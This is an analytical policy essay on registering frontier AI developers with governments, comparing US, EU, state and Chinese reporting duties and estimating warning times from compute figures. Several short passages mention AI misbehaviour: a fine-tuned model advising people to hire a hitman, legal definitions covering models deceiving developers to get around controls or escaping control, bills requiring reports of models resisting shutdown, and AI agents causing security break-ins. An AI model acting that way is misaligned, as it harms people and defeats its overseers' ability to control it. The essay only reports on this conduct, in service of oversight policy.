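# What governments gain from registering frontier AI: visibility without the power to approve

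## What registration is and what governments cannot see without it

In AI policy, registration is a legal duty for developers to file specified facts about themselves or their models with a government body, which keeps the filings in a register. The body cannot reject a complete filing, so a developer that has filed may proceed as planned. Supporters want the duty to apply only to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most advanced level, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

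The argument for registration starts from the claim that officials do not know, and cannot easily find out, who is training which models, where and when. This is truer of some stages of a model's life cycle than of others.

### What outsiders can see as a company builds a model

Developers first need computing power, and outsiders can see much of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes how the research group tracks 13 of the largest American data centres using satellite images and building permits. It estimates each site's power from its chillers and cooling towers, which are too big to hide. The sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt of power after construction began, so outsiders can get about a year's notice of new capacity.

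But an outsider cannot tell from a building what runs inside it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing each leading developer had at the end of 2025, and its range for Google DeepMind is the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million of Nvidia's top-end H100 chips. The totals also combine research, training and answering customers. With a million such chips, a company could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 at once, so an outsider who knows how many chips it has still knows nothing about any particular run.

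Next the developer collects and cleans data and starts pre-training, in which the model processes huge amounts of text, images and audio while an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, or weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. No public sign marks the start or the end, so outsiders rely on what the company tells them, and companies have been telling less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they make public. The average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and training data and training compute were among the most opaque topics. The researchers had changed their questions and added new companies, which makes the two averages harder to compare. Clearer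 evidence is that AI21 Labs, which published its training compute in 2024, no longer did so in 2025.

In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers refine the raw model with selected examples and rewards, testing as they go, until it meets their specification. Companies tend to publish test results at release, but Wan and colleagues found that they often omit the detail needed to repeat the tests, and that only some give outside testers access before release.

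A company often uses a new model internally before any public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that built it. This stage can last months. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before it released GPT-4, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among models that staff appear to have used before the public could. Some models may never be released. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty people's guesses are weak evidence, but they describe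 a plausible commercial incentive, which is a head start in building the next model.

Internal deployment is the stage outsiders see least, because the model has no outside users to complain about it and no independent researchers, journalists or competitors examining it. Yet it may run with fewer safeguards than a public model and have permission to edit the company's code or launch training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose which tasks such models do, how long they work without a human steering them, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Outsiders cannot learn any of this from satellite photographs. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

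Once a model is released, governments can see only part of how it is used. Anyone can now use it, but the company may also continue to use it internally for sensitive work. Charnock and colleagues therefore define internal models by what they are used for, and include models already sold to the public.

### Registration, notification and licence

A registration duty requires a company to file standing information about itself or its products. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of American food facilities, which must file their name, address, contact details and types of food with the Food and Drug Administration. A notification duty requires a company to report a single event. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the federal government of any model whose training passed 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump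 revoked the order in January 2025. A licence is a permission that the government may refuse. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of medicines, which a company can sell only after proper testing.

The names of existing schemes do not reliably show whether they are registration or licensing. The American scheme for pesticides is called "registration", but the Environmental Protection Agency can refuse an application, so it is in substance a licensing scheme.

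Governments must also decide who can read the filing. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026), forthcoming in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, makes the fullest recent case for registration. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, wants developers to disclose only to the government, much as taxpayers do. This kind of registration is meant to inform the state, and other laws can inform the public. A country could therefore have an excellent register while its companies' scores for public transparency kept falling.

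Charnock and colleagues suggest high-level summaries for the public and fuller reports for regulators. If a company had to publish how much of its computing it had moved from customers to internal research, rivals would learn something about its strategy, and Charnock and colleagues worry that they might speed up their own research in response. This arrangement assumes that the government can keep the fuller reports secret, so Anderljung and colleagues want it to collect only what it clearly needs and show it to few people.

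### Why a government cannot buy one and take it apart

Hadfield has three reasons for thinking that AI needs a new register, even though regulators routinely deal with other complicated private technology.

Frontier models are general-purpose, so nobody can list in advance all the uses of a model that writes text and code on any subject. Earlier AI systems did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones, inside a product or business that some regulator already knew about. Hadfield compares frontier models to electricity, which governments regulate both at the source and in the appliances that run on it.

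Even the people who make the models also understand them poorly. A learning algorithm sets the weights, so there is no human-written line of code to inspect when something goes wrong. Hadfield cites a case in which researchers trained a model further on examples of insecure code. The model became good at producing insecure code, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman.

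Companies treat how they build frontier models as a trade secret. A regulator with doubts about a car can buy one, crash it, take it apart, and interpret the wreck using publicly available physics and engineering. With a proprietary AI model, an outside tester can only send questions over the internet and read the answers, and cannot tell what filters sit in between or whether the company has altered the model since the last test. Universities cannot afford to build a copy to experiment on, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, but Hadfield argues that the methods and data behind even these models usually stay hidden, and that the companies may keep their best models back.

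Registration reduces the secrecy but not the poor understanding, because a developer can file only what it knows, and by Hadfield's own account that may not be much. At best, officials would know as much as the companies do. They might know slightly more in one respect, because a government could compare every developer's filings, while each developer can only guess what its rivals are building.

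### Legibility

Hadfield calls what governments lack here "legibility", a term from the political scientist James C. Scott. His book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about how governments make the people and places they rule readable to officials. Scott gives an example in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010). A small road in Connecticut joins Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and several other nearby towns have their own Durham Road. Locals have no trouble with these names, but they would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so the road is Route 77 on state maps. Permanent surnames, land registers and censuses similarly helped tax collectors and recruiting officers identify people and plots they had never seen.

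Hadfield sees modern registers of companies, doctors, cars and medical devices as a continuation of that history, and finds it striking that the United States had no equivalent for AI. (New York has since enacted a registration requirement.) On this view, a government cannot tax or regulate something, or even sensibly decide to leave it alone, unless it is legible.

Scott's argument only partly supports registration, however, because much of his Cato Unbound essay warns about the harm that simplified measures can do. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, because an assessor could count them from the street and their number roughly tracked the size of the house. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, and their health suffered for more than a century. Training compute is a similar proxy, since officials care about what a model can do but count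 the arithmetic used to train it because that is easier to measure. It may already be becoming a less reliable guide to capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use.

Scott also describes an outside detective who has to rely on a "local tracker" to find anyone in a closed community and is therefore easy to mislead. An agency that knows only what developers write on its forms is in much the same position. Hadfield would penalise incomplete or fraudulent filings, which should help, provided somebody outside the company can spot them.

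### Where the proposal came from

In July 2023, Anderljung and 23 co-authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes, including Hadfield, named three building blocks for regulating frontier AI: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators how companies develop their models, and ways to make developers comply with the standards. Enforcement might go as far as requiring licences for the riskiest activities. They argued that regulators who do not understand a field tend to aim at the wrong targets or choose tools that do not work. Besides registration, they suggested that regulators could gain this understanding through voluntary disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

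In the same month, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed only the registration part of that structure, with no standards to meet. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar then headed the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, and Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publisher. Under their plan, a developer would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. It would be illegal for customers as well as developers to use an unregistered model, so buyers would do much of the enforcement by asking for proof of registration. The draft EU AI Act of the time, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database.

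McKernon and colleagues, again with Hadfield as a co-author, turned the idea into a detailed design in September 2024. Their register has four purposes: monitoring the technology, enforcing rules, preparing new rules and building expertise in the public sector. Filings would include the model's general architecture, the compute and data used, the security protecting it and any test results. Developers would check their entries twice a year, and those who failed to file would be fined a percentage of turnover. McKernon and colleagues deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing among the things it could later make possible.

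Under the 2024 design, developers would file before public deployment. Hadfield and colleagues had begun from the need to know who is training the most sophisticated models, but these filings would come after training, testing and perhaps months of internal use. McKernon and colleagues chose this timing because early filings would be less accurate and companies train many models that they never release. They also accept that governments should eventually be able to see models during development. But the register would have no information about a model during the stages that outsiders see least, and it would never list a model that stayed inside the company. A duty to notify the government of large training runs, like the one in the 2023 order, avoids both problems.

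### Where to draw the line

A register needs a threshold below which nobody has to file. Hadfield sets it at the limit of what the state already knows, rather than at the point where models become dangerous.

The threshold for registration marks the limit of the government's knowledge, because nobody can say where danger begins. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but Bengio and Hinton believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, while LeCun thinks that fear is ridiculous. A threshold based on danger would force the government to pick a side before it had gathered any evidence. It can more easily find the limit of its own knowledge. In 2023 the largest model available was GPT-4, so Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly set the line slightly above it. Hadfield uses "frontier" literally, to mean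 "unexplored territory just beyond the boundary of the legible state".

A compute threshold for registration has to be revised regularly. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and that on current trends there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A law that fixed the threshold would soon require registration of many unremarkable models. McKernon and colleagues chose their thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and expected to revise them continually. They also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on data about subjects such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. That seems sensible, since a specialised model can be hazardous even if it is much smaller than frontier models.

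Supporters say this information would help a government in four ways. It could get early warning when a model is about to do much more than its predecessors. It could send its few testers and inspectors to the models that most need them. When something went wrong, it would know whom to call and what kind of model was involved. The officials who read the filings would also come to understand the technology, and might form the core of a future expert agency. The main objection is that this information changes little if the government has no power to forbid, delay or set conditions on what it learns about.

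## What developers must already tell governments

Whether a government gets any of these benefits depends on what the law requires developers to report, and how early. The United States introduced the first reporting duty aimed at frontier models, but that duty is no longer in force.

### The federal duty that ended in January 2025

President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were developing a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold or had shown they intended to. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, how they protected it against theft and sabotage, who owned and held the weights, and how the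 model had performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous.

A separate duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second to report its existence, location and total computing power. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 12 days, though real clusters run well below their maximum and would take longer. Officials would therefore have had a list of places where somebody could train a frontier model, as well as a list of the companies doing so.

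In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting routine. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP, or expected to within six months, or if it had a large enough computing cluster. The bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to have to report. The Defense Production Act kept the answers confidential, and anyone who wilfully refused to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

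The bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The bureau had got no further than a pilot survey, so the government mostly lost information it would have started receiving soon afterwards. Grok-3, probably the first model above the threshold, came out a month after the revocation. Its training had begun while the order was still in force, so officials could have learned about it before the public did if a system of quarterly notices had been working.

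### The European Union's two-week notice

The closest current equivalent to the revoked order is the EU's AI Act, whose threshold is ten times lower. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it. The European Commission, which runs the scheme through its AI Office, was reviewing that figure in 2026, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Article 52* of the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of it becoming known that the model will.

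Companies set aside computing power long before they use it, so according to the EU AI Act's preamble, they can tell before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Read strictly, Article 52 requires them to give notice while the model is still in training, and perhaps before training has started. They would file much later under the register that McKernon and colleagues designed.

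The strict reading may not hold. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the model on the market, which is hard to reconcile with the article requiring notice. A developer could argue that it owes no notice until it has decided to sell the model in Europe, and that it never owes one for a model it keeps to itself.

The notice can be short, but it must show that the model meets the condition, usually with an estimate of training compute. The provider may attach an argument that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission is not persuaded, the classification stands. The Commission can also classify a model without having been notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The provider must then wait six months before requesting a reassessment. Article 52 determines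 which rules apply to a model, but it does not require providers to get permission or allow the Commission to refuse a notice.

Article 52 does not require providers to disclose where they train their models. The Commission can, however, request the technical documentation that providers must keep, which covers the model's architecture, the computing used, the training time and the energy consumed. Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". A provider that fails to meet these duties risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

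The notification duty began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until a year later. According to the Commission, the Act does not apply until August 2, 2027 to general-purpose models that were on the market before the duty began.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) publicises a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, but mentions no list of models. In September, after OpenAI's AI agents had caused a series of security incidents, the Commission would not say which versions of models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern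 mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The AI Office probably has its own list of companies with systemic-risk models, however. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. The office had to know which companies had such models to send them those questions. It may have learned this from notices, public information or both, so the letters are only weak evidence that Article 52 is working.

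### California: reports without a register

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires several kinds of report but no registration. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company comes under the law when it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to tell the state that it has started.

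Developers' reports to the state go to its Office of Emergency Services, the agency that handles earthquakes and wildfires. Large developers must send it a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

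These summaries are the first American filings to deal with internal deployment, but the developer has a lot of control over them. A summary is due every three months by default, though a company can substitute "another reasonable schedule" by writing to the office. The statute does not specify what a summary must contain, so a company could leave out which models it had assessed, what they were doing or how much computing power they used. Charnock and colleagues recommend much more detailed disclosures.

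All frontier developers, not only large ones, must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. An incident without harm counts only if a model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 tested the limits of this definition.

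The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff who need to see them. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but the statute does not similarly permit them to share the summaries. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly account of the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

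The other disclosures SB 53 requires are public. Large developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include the training compute, or when and where the model was trained.

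The legislature seems to have noticed that outsiders may struggle to tell which developers the law covers. By January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions, and it must consider whether someone other than the developer could verify that a model meets them.

### New York: a register without models

New York will have a list of large frontier developers, which California lacks. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes these as bringing the Act closer to California's law while leaving some differences. For a government that wants to know who is building frontier models, the most important difference is section 1428. From January 1, 2027, it bars large frontier developers from developing,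 deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York without a current disclosure statement on file.

Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* sets out what a developer must disclose. It must give its name and every name it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and each New York office, and three contacts, the first of whom must answer official inquiries. If the developer or its parent company is privately held, it must also list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more, and everyone who did in the past five years. If it is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50 per cent or more, so a company with widely spread shares would list no owners.

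The statement does not identify individual models or training runs. An official could learn from it that a company exists, who owns it and how to contact it, but not whether it is training a model or how large the training run is. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owner or the reported facts materially change. Starting a new training run does not require an early renewal, because it does neither.

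Section 1428 may offer a way around this. It requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new AI office that will run the scheme within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could read this as permission to ask about training runs, although a developer could reply that the statute's own list is complete. If the office did ask, New York's register would come much closer to what Hadfield proposes, and the state would not need a new law.

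Section 1428 bans developers from operating without a statement, but it does not create a licence, because it gives the office no grounds for refusing a complete filing. A developer that does not file, or does not correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, and must also pay any overdue contribution to the scheme's running costs. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. It is in addition to any other penalties under the Act, but on its own it would hardly deter a company with a reason to hide.

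The office must publish the list of developers that have filed, without their contact details. Under other parts of the Act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, large developers must publish a yearly framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, and all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a model. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. So New York will learn about a particular model when the public does, or when its developer reports a safety incident.

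### Illinois and China

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that it closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds. Unlike those laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The audits could improve the quality of developers' other filings, because an outside auditor might notice errors in them.

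China's scheme, which dates from August 2023, is aimed instead at what chatbots say to the public. If a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process, and 302 had done so by the end of 2024. Although the Chinese term translates as "filing", officials generally test a service before it launches and can hold it back, so the scheme works more like licensing. It has no compute threshold, and a company that trained a very powerful model for its own researchers would not have to file anything.

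### Bills in Congress

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would again require developers to report to the federal government. The broader one is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's bill record, *US HB9925*, lists Republican and Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. They introduced the bill in July 2026, and in September it was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

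Its registration clause copies New York's almost word for word, including the requirement to list three contacts and the 5 per cent owners. Developers would file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, renew every year instead of every two, and pay $10,000 for each day without a valid statement. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* accurately calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. Like New York's, it would list only developers, not their models or training runs.

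The bill's reporting duties would reveal more. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they had good reason to believe one had happened. Stolen weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if they caused no death or injury, which California's definition requires. Large developers would still send summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, but could change that schedule only with the Under Secretary's agreement. Developers that blacked out parts of their public reports would have to give the Under Secretary the full version. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day.

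The FRONTIER Act also goes well beyond registration. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Commerce temporarily suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also bar states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. That clause is aimed at the Californian, New York and Illinois laws, and might soon end New York's register if the Act passed.

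Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower bill, H.R. 9477, on June 25, 2026. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that it went to the same committee with no other sponsors. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would give developers seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about certain dangerous abilities and behaviour. These include abilities that could materially help somebody attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, and evidence that a model can, without prompting, greatly speed up AI research. Developers would also have to report a model that tried to evade human oversight or resist being shut down, and any near miss that ended harmlessly only by luck.

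This would require reporting much sooner than the state laws do, because developers would have to report an ability when they discovered it, before anyone had used it to do harm. It would also apply to unreleased models. Bad behaviour that testers deliberately provoked would be exempt if the model was not in live use and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would act the same way in live use.

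In return, no court could admit a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it, except for breaches of the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use a report to prevent or respond to a danger, and could prosecute if they found the same facts independently. If a report described an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours. A developer that failed to report could be penalized up to $2 million a day.

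The bill's lack of a register is a practical problem. The Secretary would have 180 days to decide by regulation which developers and models the bill covered, giving particular weight to whether a model was capable of the behaviour that must be reported. But the government would make that choice before receiving any reports, and would be likely to miss unreleased models it had never heard of.

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. The same is true of a 2025 bill that relies on testing instead of reports. That bill would have the Energy Department evaluate models above 10^26 operations, sometimes in classified conditions, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

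### Who, which model, where and when

The table compares how well these duties would answer the four questions. It leaves out Illinois, whose law largely follows those of the other two states.

| Duty | Who is developing? | Which model? | Where? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the proposed rule (revoked; rule never adopted) | Yes | Yes, above 10^26 FLOP | Yes, location of large clusters | Yes, up to six months ahead |
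| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Yes, if the model is for the EU market | Yes, above 10^25 FLOP | No | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will |
| California, SB 53 | Only through other reports | At release, or after an incident | No | Release date only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, with owners and contacts | At release, or after an incident | Offices only | Release date only |
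| China, generative AI filing | Yes, for services to the public | Yes, for services to the public | No | Around launch |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Yes, with owners and contacts | At release, or after an incident | Offices only | Release date only |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (pending) | Only those with something to report | Yes, if dangerous | No | Within seven days of discovery |

Governments learn least about where models are trained. A New York filing might give an address in San Francisco for a company whose training runs take place in Texas or Tennessee. Only the revoked order required companies to report the location of the computers, and only that order placed a duty on whoever possessed them, even if that company wasn't building a model itself. Lawmakers have since had other aims. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus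 among the American states and the EU that frontier developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws are meant to make companies commit to a safety policy and follow it, not to show officials who is training what.

The American registers also leave gaps in who must register, because they select companies partly by revenue. New York's covers only developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would cover those with $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the same period. Both would exempt a well-funded start-up that sold nothing, however large its training runs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a company worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website, and such a company would not have to register as long as its revenue stayed low enough. This seems a poor way to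 choose, because outsiders know least about companies with no customers. A test based on spending or compute alone would cover them.

Only Article 52 of the EU AI Act now requires developers to report a training run before the model exists. Most frontier developers are American, but the US federal government has no standing legal right to be told about their training runs and must rely on what the companies volunteer. The European Commission has that right, at least for models intended for the European market.

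## Early warning of jumps in capability

A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is larger or earlier than the previous trend implied. A government that hears of one in advance can prepare. For example, if it expected a model to be unusually good at breaking into computers, it could urge hospitals and power companies to fix their software before criminals had a similar model. Registration would help only if the filing arrived early enough and officials could tell from it that a jump was coming. The warning time is fairly easy to calculate, and for many training runs it is ample. Working out from a filing what a model will be able to do is much harder.

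### From a filing to a warning

GovAI, an AI governance research institute, published one of the most concrete plans for using such filings, Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*. Written after OpenAI declined to publish how much compute it used for GPT-4, the paper argues that the British government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming" and proposes a voluntary pilot to fix this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung, Hadfield and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more general procedure, which could be voluntary or part of a law.

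Mulani and Whittlestone want companies to send officials a "training run report" in stages, with the first version ideally arriving at least a month before training starts. It would cover the planned compute, the number, type and location of the chips, who provides them, and what the company wants the model to do. The company would update the report during training and again before release, ideally at least a month ahead. The pre-release version would include the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing weapons or spreading copies of itself.

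Officials can then estimate roughly how good the model will be in general by comparing its planned compute with that of earlier models and extending the trend in those models' test scores. This won't reveal which particular abilities it will have, but Kolt and colleagues ask for details that might. In their example for biology, the developer lists all the biological data it used in training and any methods it used to improve the model at particular biological tasks. For cybersecurity, the developer states whether it intends the model for offensive operations. Officials would have reason to ask about a model trained on a large collection of virology protocols, even if the model is small.

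The government needs specialists to interpret such details. Mulani and Whittlestone suggest a team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts, possibly on loan from other organisations. Three people can't cover virology, hacking and machine learning in any depth, so a team that small would depend on outside help. Kolt and colleagues would give independent experts in universities and civil society access to some of the filings, but only the material on risks, harms and safeguards. Details of training runs would go to the government alone, because they are commercially sensitive. So an outside virologist could help officials interpret a finished model's test results, but could not see the list of training data from which they might have spotted the danger months earlier.

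If something looks worrying, officials ask for more information. Kolt and colleagues suggest, for example, that national security experts in government might propose further tests of a model after a report about new cyber or biological abilities. Each round of questions takes time. The Commerce Department's abandoned rule would have given companies 30 days to answer.

Finally, officials warn those who can act. In the British plan, these include regulators, the bodies that write technical standards, and the government's security and scientific advisers. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the relevant filings directly, which would remove a step. IFP, a Washington think tank, would let the federal body that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advise senior officials directly.

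The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* describes a process with fewer steps. In its example, a company discovers during development that a model can find and exploit weaknesses in simulated computer systems without human help. The company tells a government coordinator, who assesses the report and passes it to a working group. The warning then reaches "defenders", the companies and agencies that can protect the systems at risk. Officials wouldn't have to guess at the model's abilities, because the company would already have observed them. But they would lose the weeks or months of notice that a filing at the start of training would give.

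The plans from GovAI and from Kolt and colleagues both depend heavily on developers' own tests. Both groups warn that a company required to report bad results may test less, and they suggest some protection from legal liability for what companies disclose. That seems a reasonable concession, because test results are the only part of a filing that describes what a model can do rather than what went into it.

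### How much time a filing buys

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, five times the usual American threshold, on 100,000 chips. Each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of an Nvidia H100. Together they do 4×10^19 operations a second, so the run takes 1.25×10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

If the company must notify the government when the run starts, officials have 145 days before training ends. If it must notify them only when the run passes 10^26 FLOP, about 29 days in, they have 116 days. If the company then takes two weeks to file, as Article 52 of the EU AI Act allows, that falls to 102 days.

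In general, the warning in days is (C − C₀) ÷ (86,400 × N × r) − d. Here C is the total compute of the run, C₀ is the threshold, N is the number of chips, r is the number of useful operations each chip does per second, d is the number of days the company takes to file, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table shows what happens to the same run when the company uses more chips.

| Number of chips | Length of run (days) | Days left on passing 10^26 FLOP | Days left after two weeks to file |
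|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 | 116 | 102 |
| 200,000 | 72 | 58 | 44 |
| 500,000 | 29 | 23 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 14 | 12 | None; training ends 2 days before the deadline |

Faster chips have the same effect as more chips. A million chips is a plausible number, since the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 was the equivalent of a million H100s, although a company is unlikely to use all its chips for one run. Companies with more chips also tend to train larger models, so real runs may not get much shorter.

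Late filing does the most damage when the run is short, because the delay takes up a larger share of the time officials have. If the company files a month late, officials still have 72 days with 100,000 chips, but only 14 with 200,000. If they then need a 30-day round of questions to understand the filing, it will take longer than the 14 days left in the faster case.

The margin also depends on how far the run goes past the threshold. A run of 1.2×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips crosses the threshold on day 29 and finishes on day 35, before the two-week filing period ends. The lack of warning probably matters less in this case, because a run that barely qualifies is less likely to produce something extraordinary. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the company in the main example would cross after three days, and officials would have 128 days after the filing deadline instead of 102.

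Notice before training gives governments even more warning. Mulani and Whittlestone's extra month would bring the total to about 175 days. The American rule, which covered runs that companies expected to start within six months, could have given nearly eleven months.

If officials are worried about what the public might do with the model, the time spent testing it before release adds to all these figures. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, and a similar delay would turn 102 days into more than nine months. But six months was unusually long, and a company that fears being overtaken has reason to spend less time on testing.

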